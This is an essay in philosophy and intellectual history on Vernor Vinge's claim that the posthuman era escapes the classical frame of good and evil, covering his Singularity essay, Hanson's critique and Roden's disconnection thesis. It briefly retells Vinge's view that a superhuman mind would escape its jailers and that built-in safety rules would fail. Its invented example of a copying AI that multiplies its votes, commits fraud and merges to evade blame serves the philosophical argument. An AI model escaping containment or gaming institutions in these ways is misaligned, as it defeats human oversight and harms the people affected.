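# Vernor Vinge's claim that the post-Singularity era is "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil"

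## The sentence, the essay around it and its published versions

"The Coming Technological Singularity" is a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician, computer scientist and science-fiction novelist. It is about what happens once technology produces minds more intelligent than human ones, an event Vinge called the Singularity. In the posthuman era that follows, beings descended from humans or human technology, but no longer human, dominate the world. In his last paragraphs Vinge wrote that this era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". His next sentence gives a reason for this, and shortly afterwards he says that some notions of ethics would still apply.

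Vinge taught mathematics and computing at San Diego State University and later left to write full time, according to Max More in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. He died on 20 March 2024, aged 79. He first wrote about the Singularity in a 1983 opinion piece for *Omni*, as he notes in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He then took the idea to VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organisers explain in the foreword to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), that they wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two fields. Vinge spoke on the first day, to an audience that had also come to hear about Mars rovers and space propulsion.

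### The argument up to the closing passage

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) named four ways superhuman intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single entity. People might become so closely connected to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and thought it would be much easier than building artificial intelligence from scratch. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

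Vinge thought that more intelligent minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He called this a singularity because he thought existing models of the future would fail at that point.

He then distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, and the closing passage depends on the distinction. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs faster. Vinge gives the example of a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom. A strongly superhuman mind differs in kind. Vinge illustrates this with a dog's mind running at enormous speed, which he suggests could go through a thousand years of "doggy living" without reaching a single human insight. He admits that it is hard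 to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but he thinks it is the better guide to the world after the Singularity, and he complains that most speculation is about the weak kind. The difference matters for ethics because a society of very fast humans would still be a society of separate people, and it is hard to see why good and evil should mean anything new there.

Vinge doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity. In his view, every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets it first. He also did not expect people to keep superhuman minds locked up, or to make them safe with built-in rules, since a machine with strict rules would lose out to one without them. He therefore asked how bad the posthuman era could be, and answered "pretty bad".

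Vinge suspects that human extinction may not be the scariest possibility. He asks the reader to think of the different ways humans relate to animals. A posthuman world would still have plenty of jobs for minds of roughly human ability, as controllers inside devices or as self-aware parts in the lower workings of a larger mind. Some of these minds might only process signals. Others might be very like us, but with a single-minded dedication that would put them in a mental hospital today. Vinge says these creatures might be the closest thing to a human being in the new world.

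Later he imagines the best case, in which we could have the Singularity exactly as we liked. Humans would become their own successors, and their memory of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and might even seem to be the masters of godlike slaves. People could live as long as the universe lasts.

Even this troubles him. A mind that never grows can't live forever, because within a few millennia it would repeat itself like a tape loop and hardly seem a person. So it has to grow, and Vinge asks what fellow-feeling it can have, once it has grown enough, with the person it started as. The same difficulty comes up more directly in the way strongly superhuman minds would communicate. He expects them to exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows, and he asks what happens when they can copy and merge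 pieces of an ego, or when a self-awareness can grow and shrink to suit the problem at hand. He says the era would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be".

### The closing paragraphs

At this point Vinge writes that his best case fits our happiest dreams, since people could truly know one another and understand the deepest mysteries, but that it is also "a lot like the worst case scenario" he had described earlier.

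Vinge doesn't explain how his worst and best cases are alike. The most natural reading is probably that human-sized minds become parts of bigger ones in both. In the worst case somebody uses them as components, and in the best case they grow and merge by choice. Someone who cares about remaining the particular person he is might see little difference between the two.

Vinge's famous remark answers his own question, "Which is the valid viewpoint?" His reason is that the classical frame assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with only thin, slow links between them. Blame and desert, for instance, seem to require that whoever did the deed still exists afterwards. A similar question came up on the second day of the symposium, when participants in a workshop led by the roboticist Hans Moravec wondered whether murder would be the same thing in a universe that held back-up copies of your soul, according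 to the notes NASA published.

Vinge then says the new era does fit a "larger tradition of change and cooperation" that may be older than biological life. He gave an example during the symposium's panel discussion, after Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would compete as organisms do. Vinge replied that there are many styles of Darwinian evolution. He said bacteria can pass genetic material to one another, so bacteria as a whole have more in common than the members of any human enterprise do, and competition among such creatures wouldn't look much like what an animal expects.

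He then says that some notions of ethics would apply in such an era. He says he sees only "glimmerings" of them, and he offers two. One is that rules might distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Presumably two minds with a fast enough link would count as one self, though Vinge doesn't develop the idea.

His other example is the Meta-Golden Rule, which he credits to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good had described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpasses every human designs better machines, which in turn design better ones. Vinge paraphrases the rule as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." It applies to a world with many ranks of minds, where almost everyone has both superiors and inferiors. Vinge calls it wonderful and paradoxical, and reports that most of his friends don't believe it. Its payoff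 is less clear than that of the ordinary Golden Rule, under which the person you treat well may be able to return the favour. Here your inferiors can do little for you, and nothing obvious obliges your superiors to notice how you behaved. Vinge suggests that if humans managed to follow the rule, that might be some indication of how plausible such kindness is in this universe.

The rule's attribution rests on Vinge's memory. He recalled hearing of it in the 1960s, could not find the source, and used his reference list to ask for help finding it. A rule about superiors and inferiors also applies only to minds distinct enough to rank. It would suit a world of very unequal minds better than one where minds constantly merge, so it is a rather awkward example of an ethics outside the classical frame.

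Vinge goes on to say that mind and self will be far more changeable than before, but that much of what we value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost. He ends by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, who defined God as "what mind becomes when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension".

### Three versions of the text

The words around the quotation vary between published versions. The version described so far is the one in the proceedings, and the copy on Vinge's university web page has the same wording. Whole Earth Review (1993), a California magazine, ran a shorter text in its Winter issue. Stewart Brand, who had invited Vinge to contribute, explains in his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) that Vinge revised the NASA paper and sent it in. Vinge therefore probably made the cuts himself, though an editor may have been involved.

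The magazine text keeps the remark about good and evil unchanged but omits the question before it. "In fact, I think the new era" now directly follows the comparison with the worst case, so it reads more like a further thought than an answer. The magazine text also omits Good's rule, both from the last paragraph and from the earlier discussion of the worst case, which leaves the bandwidth idea as the only example of an ethics that might survive. Where the NASA paper has "there *are* notions of ethics that would apply", with the stress on "are", Vinge now writes that "certain notions of ethics would apply".

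That last change probably matters little, since Vinge affirms in both versions that some ethics carries over. The stressed "are" seems meant to keep readers from taking the previous lines as a denial of ethics altogether. "Certain notions" is less emphatic, and it hints a little more clearly that other notions would drop out.

In 2003 Vinge returned to the magazine text and added comments between its paragraphs. Max More and Natasha Vita-More printed the result ten years later in *The Transhumanist Reader*, as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). The remark about good and evil is again unchanged. Good's rule is back, but only in a comment on the worst case rather than in the closing paragraph, and Vinge still can't find the reference. Beside the lines on copying and merging egos, he refers readers to a 1996 essay, "Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?", for slightly more detail. The reprint's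 source note could mislead anyone quoting it, because it gives the title of the NASA paper although the text follows the magazine.

So Vinge had at least two occasions to withdraw or soften the remark, and he did neither. Each time, he also kept the reason for it and the statement that some ethics would apply.

### Where the quotation stops

A web page of quotations from Vinge prints the remark out of context, as a separate item. It keeps the reason that follows the remark but leaves out "In fact" and the question. The item just before it is the paragraph on the best case, which mentions immortality, and the page omits everything in between about minds that grow and merge.

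Ending the quotation at "good and evil" does more damage, because it cuts Vinge's reason and leaves the reader to guess one. His reason is that the classical frame assumes a kind of mind that the new era would lack. This is an inapplicability claim, that some moral concepts would not apply to the posthuman era however much we knew about it. The obvious guess is instead an unknowability claim, that we can't say how good the posthuman era would be because we can't know what it would be like. Vinge certainly had some sympathy with that claim too. Elsewhere in the essay he describes science-fiction writers who feel "an opaque wall across the future", and the closing line from Dyson is about minds beyond our comprehension. But a detailed and accurate report from the year 3000 would remove only the unknowability problem, because the minds it described would still be merged and the concepts that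 assume separate minds would still not apply to them.

The short quotation also makes the remark look broader than it was. Vinge was choosing between two views of his best case, in which humans have become something greater and nobody has wiped them out. His words are about "the new era" in general, so a broader reading is possible, but it fits poorly with the rest of the essay, where he freely ranks outcomes. He lists extinction under "pretty bad" and says that amplifying the intelligence of a few individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He also says humans have the freedom to set the initial conditions, and so to make things happen in ways that are "less inimical than others". He was still ranking outcomes in his 2003 comments, where the "most nightmarish" path he could think of was an arms race in which two states build superhuman minds and surrender all human judgment in the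 last few hours.

Someone who thought that good and evil did not apply at all to what was coming would have little reason to write any of this. Perhaps Vinge was just imprecise at the end of a long paper. The more charitable reading is that he thought we could call the ways into the posthuman era, and their effects on people now alive, good or evil, but doubted that those terms would describe life among minds that no longer stay separate.

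## Vinge's view: good and evil presuppose separate, lasting minds

Vinge's claim that the post-Singularity era would not fit the classical frame of good and evil expands easily into an argument. Thinking in terms of good and evil assumes that minds have clear boundaries and stay much the same over time. Strongly superhuman minds would not be like that, so the frame would not fit them.

Vinge needs "assumes" to mean that moral concepts stop making sense, or stop giving answers, once minds are no longer separate. Their origin among separate minds is not enough to show this, because plenty of ideas work well outside the conditions they developed in.

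### Bacteria, companies and a network of minds

Vinge (1996) describes the kind of world he had in mind more fully in *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, an essay mainly about evolution that he wrote for that year's British National Science Fiction Convention. He objects to the idea that evolution must mean one creature succeeding at another's expense, and his counterexample is again the bacteria that swap genes. They compete and even consume one another, but the losers often contribute to later solutions. He compares the whole bacterial kingdom to a library that holds some four billion years of solutions. Animals like us have a much stronger sense of where the self stops, and Vinge thinks this is why many people find evolution so unpleasant.

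It's unclear how much comfort to take from this. A bacterium whose genes live on in its rivals is still dead. The information survives, but that is good news only for someone who already cares more about the information than about whoever carried it.

Business corporations suit Vinge's purpose better. They compete mainly through knowledge, and very few of the people involved die when one fails. They also vary hugely in size and can grow or shrink, so a corporation is a sort of self with no fixed size. But corporate failure is fairly harmless because the employees are the separate, lasting individuals that the classical frame assumes, and they go on to find other jobs.

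Vinge then imagines a worldwide network of billions of nodes, many of them superhuman. A node with only a slow link to the rest has a recognisable identity, but the links keep changing, and the identities change with them. A very large organism might form to work on an extremely complex problem, then find it more efficient to break down into "smaller souls", perhaps of human size, for work that needs mobility. Competition in this network is more like sharing, since the losers keep taking part.

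Vinge admits that this world is still frightening, because it undermines the notion of a persistent self, which he calls the bedrock of existence for most of us. He then says that it "need not be a cruel world". To call a world cruel is to say that some of those in it make others suffer and don't care, or enjoy it, so Vinge is using a moral word about minds that, on his account, don't fit the frame of good and evil. This is consistent with his 1993 claim that some notions of ethics would still apply. Cruelty is apparently one of them, and "need not" suggests that the network could turn out cruel.

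### Philosophers who arrive at the same premise

The strongest support for Vinge's premise comes from philosophers who seem to have reached it independently. In a 2015 blog post, *How Robots and Monsters Might Break*, Eric Schwitzgebel of the University of California, Riverside, argues that all our moral systems, whether based on duties, consequences or virtues, assume a community of "stably distinct individuals" with roughly equal mental capacities. Without that assumption, he says, moral thinking breaks down.

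His example is the fission-fusion monster, a mind that can divide into several minds and merge again at will. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza (2015) describe one over four days in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*. On 31 October it is one AI of human ability. On 1 November it splits into a million AIs, each of whom applies for unemployment benefit and receives a cookie. On 2 November the million vote for their favourite candidate. On 3 November they merge into one AI, which has a million cookies and looks forward to the inauguration. An ethics that gives each individual equal rights has to be able to count individuals, and this AI can change the count whenever that benefits it.

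Schwitzgebel and Garza introduce this case through an older one. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", who gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. If a monster gets a hundred units of pleasure from a cookie and a human gets one, an ethics that maximises total pleasure gives all the cookies to the monster. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that digital minds might make this a practical problem. A natural solution is to give everyone above some threshold of rationality the same rights, however much pleasure they feel, but the fission-fusion monster poses a problem for that solution. Schwitzgebel (2026), in the draft *Strange Intelligence*, pairs the two cases, with the utility monster troubling ethics that maximises a total and the fission-fusion monster troubling ethics built on individual rights.

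Only the fission-fusion monster supports Vinge's view, though. A utility monster can be completely isolated and immutable, since it causes trouble purely through the size of its pleasures. Nozick took the utility monster as an objection to utilitarianism, and nobody concludes from it that good and evil no longer apply. Perhaps the fission-fusion monster likewise shows only that giving each individual one share was always a rule of thumb.

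Connected minds can cause the same kind of problem as minds that split. Jeff Sebo, in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, a talk on joint work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, distinguishes networked minds from combined ones. Networked minds can pass mental states to each other directly, for example by depositing an experience in the other's memory. Combined minds overlap, or one is built out of others, so the very same mental state belongs to more than one of them. Sebo thinks the Hogan twins may already be a human example of networked minds. They are joined at the head, with a bridge between their brains, and report seeing through each other's eyes. *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) goes further and argues that the twins most likely share some experiences, though practical experiments can't settle this directly.

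Shared experiences pose a problem even for someone who cares only about the total amount of pleasure. Sebo asks whether two minds that share one pleasure add one unit of pleasure to the world or two. He leans towards one, but allows that each mind's delight in it might add something. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that two separate runs of the same conscious program produce twice as much experience as one. These views are compatible because two runs are separate events, while a shared pleasure is a single event. But to calculate the total, someone would have to know which of the two was happening inside a machine.

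None of these philosophers credits Vinge's essay when discussing copying and merging, which makes their agreement with him better evidence than if they had cited it. However, those who read science fiction may have picked up the idea there. Schwitzgebel and Garza cite three of Vinge's novels, for their group minds and their sympathetic alien "spiders".

### A mind that splits into 1,000 copies

An invented example helps show which moral concepts become hard to apply. On Monday a digital mind called Tam splits into 1,000 copies. They all vote in Wednesday's town election, alongside 5,000 humans, and each copy claims $100 in emergency aid. On Thursday copy 412 cheats a shopkeeper out of $20,000. On Friday all the copies merge, and the resulting mind remembers everything each of them did.

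In the election, if every copy counts, Tam has gone from one vote to a sixth of all the votes in two days. If the copies count as one voter, a copy who wants to leave and live alone has a thousandth of a vote. In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his 2026 paper, Schwitzgebel considers making new copies wait seven years to vote, as immigrants often do for citizenship, but he thinks this could still bring political chaos after a few election cycles. Limiting each mind to one split a year wouldn't help much, since the population could still grow a thousandfold in a decade. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production. Still, the complaint that Tam has rigged an election is a familiar one, and it rests on an old idea about fairness, which is why the town needs a new voting rule.

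If the aid is for running costs, sharing it by need works better than sharing it by head. A thousand running copies have a thousand sets of costs, so the town could pay each copy's costs while it runs and ask for any unspent money back on Friday. Sharing is harder when the money is a return for work. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which builds on John Rawls's political philosophy, argues that an AI able to keep fair terms and pursue its own idea of a good life could claim a fair share of what it helped produce, even if it felt nothing. But Rawls thought of society as cooperation over time, between partners who are still around when the proceeds are shared. If 600 copies worked and 400 idled, there is no separate worker left on Friday to pay.

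Tam causes the most trouble when we try to assign guilt. If it planned the fraud before it split, the mind that existed on Monday is clearly guilty. But if copy 412 thought of it alone, punishing the merged mind also punishes 999 contributors who did nothing, and letting it off allows anyone to escape punishment by merging. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes counting AI agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. By that test, copy 412 probably became a separate agent when it formed its own aims, although outsiders would have to infer those aims from its behaviour, which can mislead them. By Friday, its beliefs and desires are no longer separate from those of the other copies.

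Sebo discusses a human version of this, in which your sober "day-self" wakes to find that your "night-self" has cheated on your partner. He thinks the day-self may not be to blame but may still owe an apology, much as a president can owe one for what a predecessor did. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AI instances might share responsibilities, just as we hold a person responsible today for what he did last year. Tam should surely pay the shopkeeper back, but there may be no answer to whether it also deserves to suffer for the fraud.

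Our ideas about promises apply more easily, and a promise might even forbid the merger. Suppose copy 7 promised a client to keep a secret from copy 8, who works for a rival. Merging gives the secret to a mind that was also copy 8, so copy 7 breaks its promise by merging, and we don't need any new ethics to see that. Promises made before the split are less clear. If Tam promised on Monday to spend Wednesday with a friend, one copy could presumably go on behalf of them all, though the friend might wonder whether that copy was the one who promised.

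The remaining case is murder. Suppose somebody deletes a copy a few minutes after the split. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a being that splits into five, one of whom dies after ten minutes, and they find this less of a tragedy than the death of a single being with no duplicate. The longer the copies live and diverge before one dies, the greater the loss. In *New in Draft*, Schwitzgebel argues from this that we can either keep a sharp line between dying and surviving, in which case death loses much of its moral importance, or keep that importance and accept that death comes in degrees.

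By the same reasoning, the merger might be a sort of death, since none of the thousand exists separately afterwards. If they all wanted to merge, it's hard to find a victim. But if copy 613 had taken up painting, made friends and begged to stay out, forcing it to merge would look much like killing it. Copy 613 would have suffered psychological domination and loss of identity, which *When two become one*, a paper on linking human brains, lists among the possible harms of merging.

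### How much of ethics depends on separate minds

Suppose that a faulty update left copy 88 in agony all week. The merger doesn't undo the agony, and we can say it was bad without knowing whether copy 88 was a separate person. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) argues that conscious suffering is against the interests of any being that can experience it, and that we owe it to such beings to reduce it where we can. This argument requires a being that suffers, but that being doesn't have to last long or have clear boundaries.

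A reader made a similar objection under Schwitzgebel's post. Schwitzgebel had allowed "special provisions" for animals and infants, who are not the equals of human adults. The reader replied that if morality can make exceptions for them, it can't depend very deeply on the assumption, and that what matters is whether a creature can suffer. This objection works best against the part of the assumption about equal capacities, because a dog is as distinct an individual as its owner. But it does show that protecting someone is different from holding them responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) also separates the question of which entities society must protect from the question of which it can hold responsible. Merging minds confuses questions of responsibility much more than questions of protection.

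So Vinge's inference holds for some moral concepts but not others. Deserved blame or punishment requires a wrongdoer who still exists afterwards, and equal shares require separate individuals who can be counted. Murder, as an all-or-nothing crime, requires a victim who either survives or doesn't. Suffering can be bad without any of these conditions, and coercion requires only someone with a will to override.

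The philosophers who share his premise mostly don't draw his conclusion either. Schwitzgebel and Garza incline towards moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which people can get right or wrong. They compare common-sense ethics to common-sense physics, which works for throwing stones but not for very small or very fast things. They worry that we will get the moral facts about strange minds badly wrong, which presupposes that there are such facts. They call some of these facts "implacable". They say it would be a moral disaster to build large numbers of AIs as self-aware and as capable of suffering as we are, only to torture and enslave them for trivial reasons.

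Sebo thinks ethics will have to stop treating the person as its default unit and keep track of parts and groups too. He made a similar argument about ordinary people in *The Just Soul* (2014), which holds that your day-self and night-self can be separate units of moral concern because they can stand in the "circumstances of justice". Philosophers use this term for conditions, such as conflicting aims, that make rules of fairness necessary. If Sebo is right, justice could apply inside a merged mind while its parts wanted different things.

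*Eigenism* (2026) drops the sharp line between persons. It proposes that an AI should multiply each entity's well-being by how closely that entity is connected to the AI, then try to maximize the sum of these products. This resembles Vinge's idea of telling self from others by bandwidth, except that connection here comes in degrees. An obvious drawback is that a being with no connection to the AI adds nothing to the sum, however much it suffers.

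Vinge can grant that suffering is bad whoever bears it. His best reply is that more of ethics depends on separate minds than it first appears. You may accept an hour of pain at the dentist for the sake of your teeth, but you may not inflict that hour on a stranger for the same benefit. The only difference is whether one person is involved or two, and in a network whose boundaries keep shifting, there may be no fact about how many are involved. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects* that the number of conscious subjects needn't always be a determinate whole number. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel concludes that there may therefore be no determinate answer to whether a monster that can split into a hundred should count morally as one person, a hundred, or something in between.

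Suppose copy 88's agony taught Tam how to repair a fault in all the copies. If Tam is one mind, it endured the pain for its own good. If copy 88 was a separate mind, the others benefited from its suffering. We could know everything about the pain and still be unable to say whether anyone was wronged. This might be why Vinge found his best and worst cases so alike.

It's a good reply, because exploiting others is a large part of what people mean by evil. But it works only where the boundaries between minds are unclear, and even there some judgements still hold. If every part of a network is in agony, things are going badly in it however one counts the parts. Many posthuman minds might also have clear enough boundaries. The nodes with slow links in Vinge's own network keep a recognisable identity, and Tam's copies were distinct enough on Thursday for one to cheat a shopkeeper while the other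 999 did not. Minds that can merge and split freely also may not do so. In *New in Draft* Schwitzgebel considers designing AI persons to reproduce at something like human cost and speed, so that they fit existing institutions, though he grants that the AI persons might find this needlessly restrictive.

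## The view that a posthuman future cannot be judged in advance

Vinge argues that the classical frame of good and evil won't fit posthumans because it presupposes separate minds, and he has to know that theirs would not stay separate. Many of his readers instead take the remark about good and evil as part of the unknowability claim, that we can't judge the posthuman era because we can't know what it would be like. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because someone who knew nothing about posthumans could not know that their minds merge, and so would have no reason to think the classical frame fits them worse than it fits us.

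### Hanson's objection and Vinge's reply

The economist Robin Hanson conflated the two claims in 1998 while making a sensible attack on one of them. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list for enthusiasts of radical technology.

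In his own comment, Hanson describes the Singularity as "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which "things are completely unknowable". He then lists Vinge's reasons. Posthumans would be to us as we are to goldfish. They would communicate at high and variable bandwidths, and could copy and merge pieces of ego. Good and evil would stop making sense without isolated, immutable minds. And in Vinge's view, the universe looks dead only because alien civilisations past their own Singularity are too weird for us to interact with.

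Hanson compiled this list from different sources. The wall and the lines on good and evil come from separate passages of the 1993 essay. "Completely unknowable" and the weird aliens come from Vinge's answers in Kelly's *Wired* interview, *Singular Visionary* (1995). Vinge didn't offer the remark about good and evil as a reason for saying "unknowable". It looks like one in Hanson's list because it comes between the goldfish and the aliens.

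In the interview, Vinge also illustrates his worry by comparing a person who keeps growing forever to a thimble of indigo dye. Someone empties it into a bathtub, which still looks fairly blue, then into a swimming pool, and finally into the Atlantic. We know exactly where the dye went, but it is hard to say whether calling the ocean blue still makes sense. When Kelly objects that this sounds more like birth than death, Vinge replies, "Yeah, but it's the end of Kevin Kelly."

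Hanson objects that human thought is general enough to understand many kinds of mind, including minds much more capable than ours. Goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Humans have a general system. A group can also often understand what is too complex for one person. Hanson allows that we may need new concepts to understand the most competitive new minds, but sees little reason to think nobody could explain those concepts to us.

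This is a strong objection to the claim that we can't know what a posthuman future will be like. It doesn't affect the claim that the classical frame of good and evil won't apply to that future, because that claim doesn't depend on our ignorance. If Hanson is right, we could come to understand merging minds very well, and Vinge could then be more confident that they don't fit the frame.

Other contributors also doubted that posthumans would be wholly unknowable. Finney (1998) pointed out that even insects can predict humans better than the usual analogy suggests. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, which amounts to a correct prediction at a butterfly's level of detail. We might likewise reach a few simple, correct conclusions about posthumans while missing nearly everything in their thoughts. But the butterfly concludes only that we are dangerous to it, and has no idea whether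 human lives are good.

The quantum theorist Michael Nielsen, whose comment appears beside Anders Sandberg's in *The Transhumanist Reader*, took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable". He said that we often can't be certain who will win an election, but we can still give one candidate much better odds than the other. He thought physics would let us rule out some posthuman futures, such as those with faster-than-light signals. He was less sure about social and political institutions, and a moral judgement would depend much more on those.

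Hanson also had the practical complaint that the word "unknowable" had stopped many intelligent people from thinking past a certain point. Nick Bostrom made the same complaint in his contribution. Hanson quoted Sandberg, who compared such talk to Christians answering a hard question with "It is the Will of God", since both stop inquiry. Sandberg also worried that it makes people feel helpless, as if whatever is coming were destiny. Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used the word this way.

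In his reply, Vinge admits that he has no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favours the strong version of the unknowability claim, but he is more confident in defending a "mild form" of it, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. He adds that over the previous five or ten years he has found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible. On this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human, but it would have extraordinarily good "intuition" because of the vast unconscious organisation underneath it.

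A creature like that would be easier to judge as well as to understand, because something at the top makes the decisions and could presumably answer for them much as a person does. So on this point Vinge's concession to Hanson also weakens his case about good and evil, although he doesn't say so.

Vinge did not rebuke his fans, but he said he likes to speculate about what superhumans might be like. He says that if change comes gradually, in what he calls a soft take-off, "it is a matter of life and death that we ...". This makes sense only if speculation can help us judge which outcomes to aim for and which to avoid.

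In *Singularity*, a message to the list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked the word. Hanson found little to object to in Vinge's refined phrase, "qualitatively less understandable", and turned to how soon and how fast the change would come. In a message of 16 September, also titled *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) wrote that his core claim did not restrict what the posthuman environment would be like, and ranked several scenarios by how likely he thought they were.

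Vinge was still worried about identity three days later, when he explained why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon", which another contributor had suggested. A horizon implies that the same person keeps travelling towards it. He thought this a poor description of an embryo becoming a child, and a worse one of distributed computer systems whose parts might some day have human abilities. By then he had softened his claim about what we can know, but he still held the premise behind his remark about good and evil.

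Vinge is partly to blame for the confusion. He attached his 1996 essay on bacteria and networks to his replies and called it one "possible flavor of unknowability", adding a "[sic]" and a smiley to acknowledge the joke. He never really gave up the word. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand summarises a later talk in which Vinge still expected a transformation whose other side is "unknowable". More, who took part in the 1998 exchange, also remembers the Singularity as a point after which we can't conceive of life.

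### Roden's posthuman impasse

The philosopher David Roden, of the Open University, has developed the remark further. Roden (2011) follows "Vinge's lead" in suggesting that human and posthuman values might be incommensurable, meaning that we could not judge both by a common standard. This might happen if posthumans did not experience themselves as lasting subjects, since it would then be hard to extend Kantian, liberal or virtue ethics to their lives.

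Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, quotes the sentence directly, but he applies it to posthumans, who "may" be too different to fit into the classical frame. Vinge wrote it about "the new era", without the "may". Roden's version is about the beings themselves, whereas an era could fail to fit because of how its minds connect to each other, even if each mind would fit on its own. Roden also ends the quotation at "good and evil", and he uses it only to clarify that calling beings posthuman doesn't mean that they would be better than us, or that there would be any shared point of view from which to compare their lives with ours.

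Later in the paper, Roden presents Vinge's reason in a different form. He takes Vinge to suggest that posthumans whose brains are richly connected might be unable to experience themselves as lasting selves. Roden supports this with the work of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher of mind who argues that our kind of subjectivity depends on having our senses and limbs in a single body. A swarm intelligence made of many mobile processors might have experiences that don't seem to belong to anyone. Liberal ethics puts great weight on a person's ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of the good life. A being with no sense of itself might lack this ability, since it might not experience itself as having a life that could go better or worse.

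Vinge was concerned with where one mind stops and another starts, while Roden is concerned with how a mind experiences itself. A robot with no links to anything else would have a clear boundary but might have no sense of self, while two people who shared all their memories might each have a strong one. Roden also says that the least our ethics arguably requires of a being is that it can feel pain, and a swarm might do that without any sense of self. So his example, like Vinge's merging minds, does little to weaken the case for concern about suffering, but it does threaten the part of ethics that depends on autonomy.

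This part of the paper supports an inapplicability claim, but its main argument is about knowledge. Roden thinks people whose technology might produce posthumans have a duty to assess that outcome, because it would be their doing and the stakes would be enormous. He thinks it would be irresponsible to ignore posthumans and consider only the effects on humans. But posthumans might be so different that we can't imagine living as they do, let alone tell whether it would be worthwhile. Assessing them therefore seems both obligatory and impossible, which Roden calls the posthuman impasse.

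Roden illustrates this view with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which autonomous software runs an economy too fast for anything with a personal consciousness to follow, and inhabited planets are pulverised for more "productive" uses. Stross can make this future dreadful because he is its author, but Roden says that if we met real posthumans, we couldn't assume that a world with posthumans and no humans would be worse than one with humans and no posthumans.

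That seems too quick, at least for this example. Those planets were inhabited, and we can say that their destruction was terrible for the inhabitants without knowing what the software's existence is worth. Roden allows that some posthuman futures would be very bad from the human point of view. The impasse is about the value of posthuman lives and comparisons that depend on it.

### Making posthumans in order to judge them

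Roden begins his answer to this problem by defining "posthuman". He groups humans with their languages, institutions, machines and domestic animals into one large system, which he calls the Wide Human. Anything that depends on the system to keep functioning and contributes something in return is part of it, including a toothbrush. A posthuman is a descendant of this system that has stopped belonging to it because of technical change, or a descendant of such a being. It might descend from us biologically, or we might have built it. Roden calls this the disconnection thesis, and compares leaving the system to going feral. He says the AI systems of 2013 were not posthuman because they needed people to build, maintain and power them.

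This definition deliberately leaves open what posthumans would think or feel. Someone who believed in a fixed human essence could judge posthumans by what they had lost. If being human requires being a moral person, for instance, and only persons have full moral worth, then a descendant who ceased to be a person would be a clear loss. Roden thinks we can do without such essences because they seem to play no part in our best scientific explanations of how species and societies arise. He therefore lacks this easy way to judge posthumans in advance.

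Roden also argues that posthumans are not beyond evaluation in principle. If a being were incomprehensible to every possible human, our inability to understand it would be part of the human essence. But if humans have no essence, there is no fixed set of things they can't understand. He adds that in practice, the technology that creates posthumans might also create intermediaries who can think in both human and posthuman ways.

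The argument about essences proves less than it seems to. Cats may have no essence either, but they still cannot learn calculus. If humans could understand posthumans only after drastic changes to their own brains, those who stayed unchanged would have to rely on what others told them. Roden largely accepts this, since he allows that anyone not altered to a similar degree might be unable to understand posthuman thinking. The intermediaries are more promising, if we could trust them.

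Roden denies that we can judge posthumans before they exist. He thinks their morally important features would be "diachronically emergent", meaning that they would result from a process over time and nobody could infer them from its starting point without letting it run. His example is the logic of Boole and Frege, which helped make programming languages possible. No one in the nineteenth century could have predicted its effect on the world. Once we have seen such an outcome, however, we can predict others of the same type.

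Roden argues that we have an interest in assessing posthumans and can do so properly only once they exist. He concludes that we have an interest in making them, or in becoming posthuman ourselves where that would help us understand them.

The trouble with this inference is that we owe an assessment of posthumans mainly because we might create them. A company that might sell a new drug ought to find out whether it is safe. If the only way to find out were to give it to everybody at once, that wouldn't give the company an interest in doing so, and the company should not sell the drug. Roden would probably reply that we can't simply decide not to create posthumans, because we don't know which technologies lead to them.

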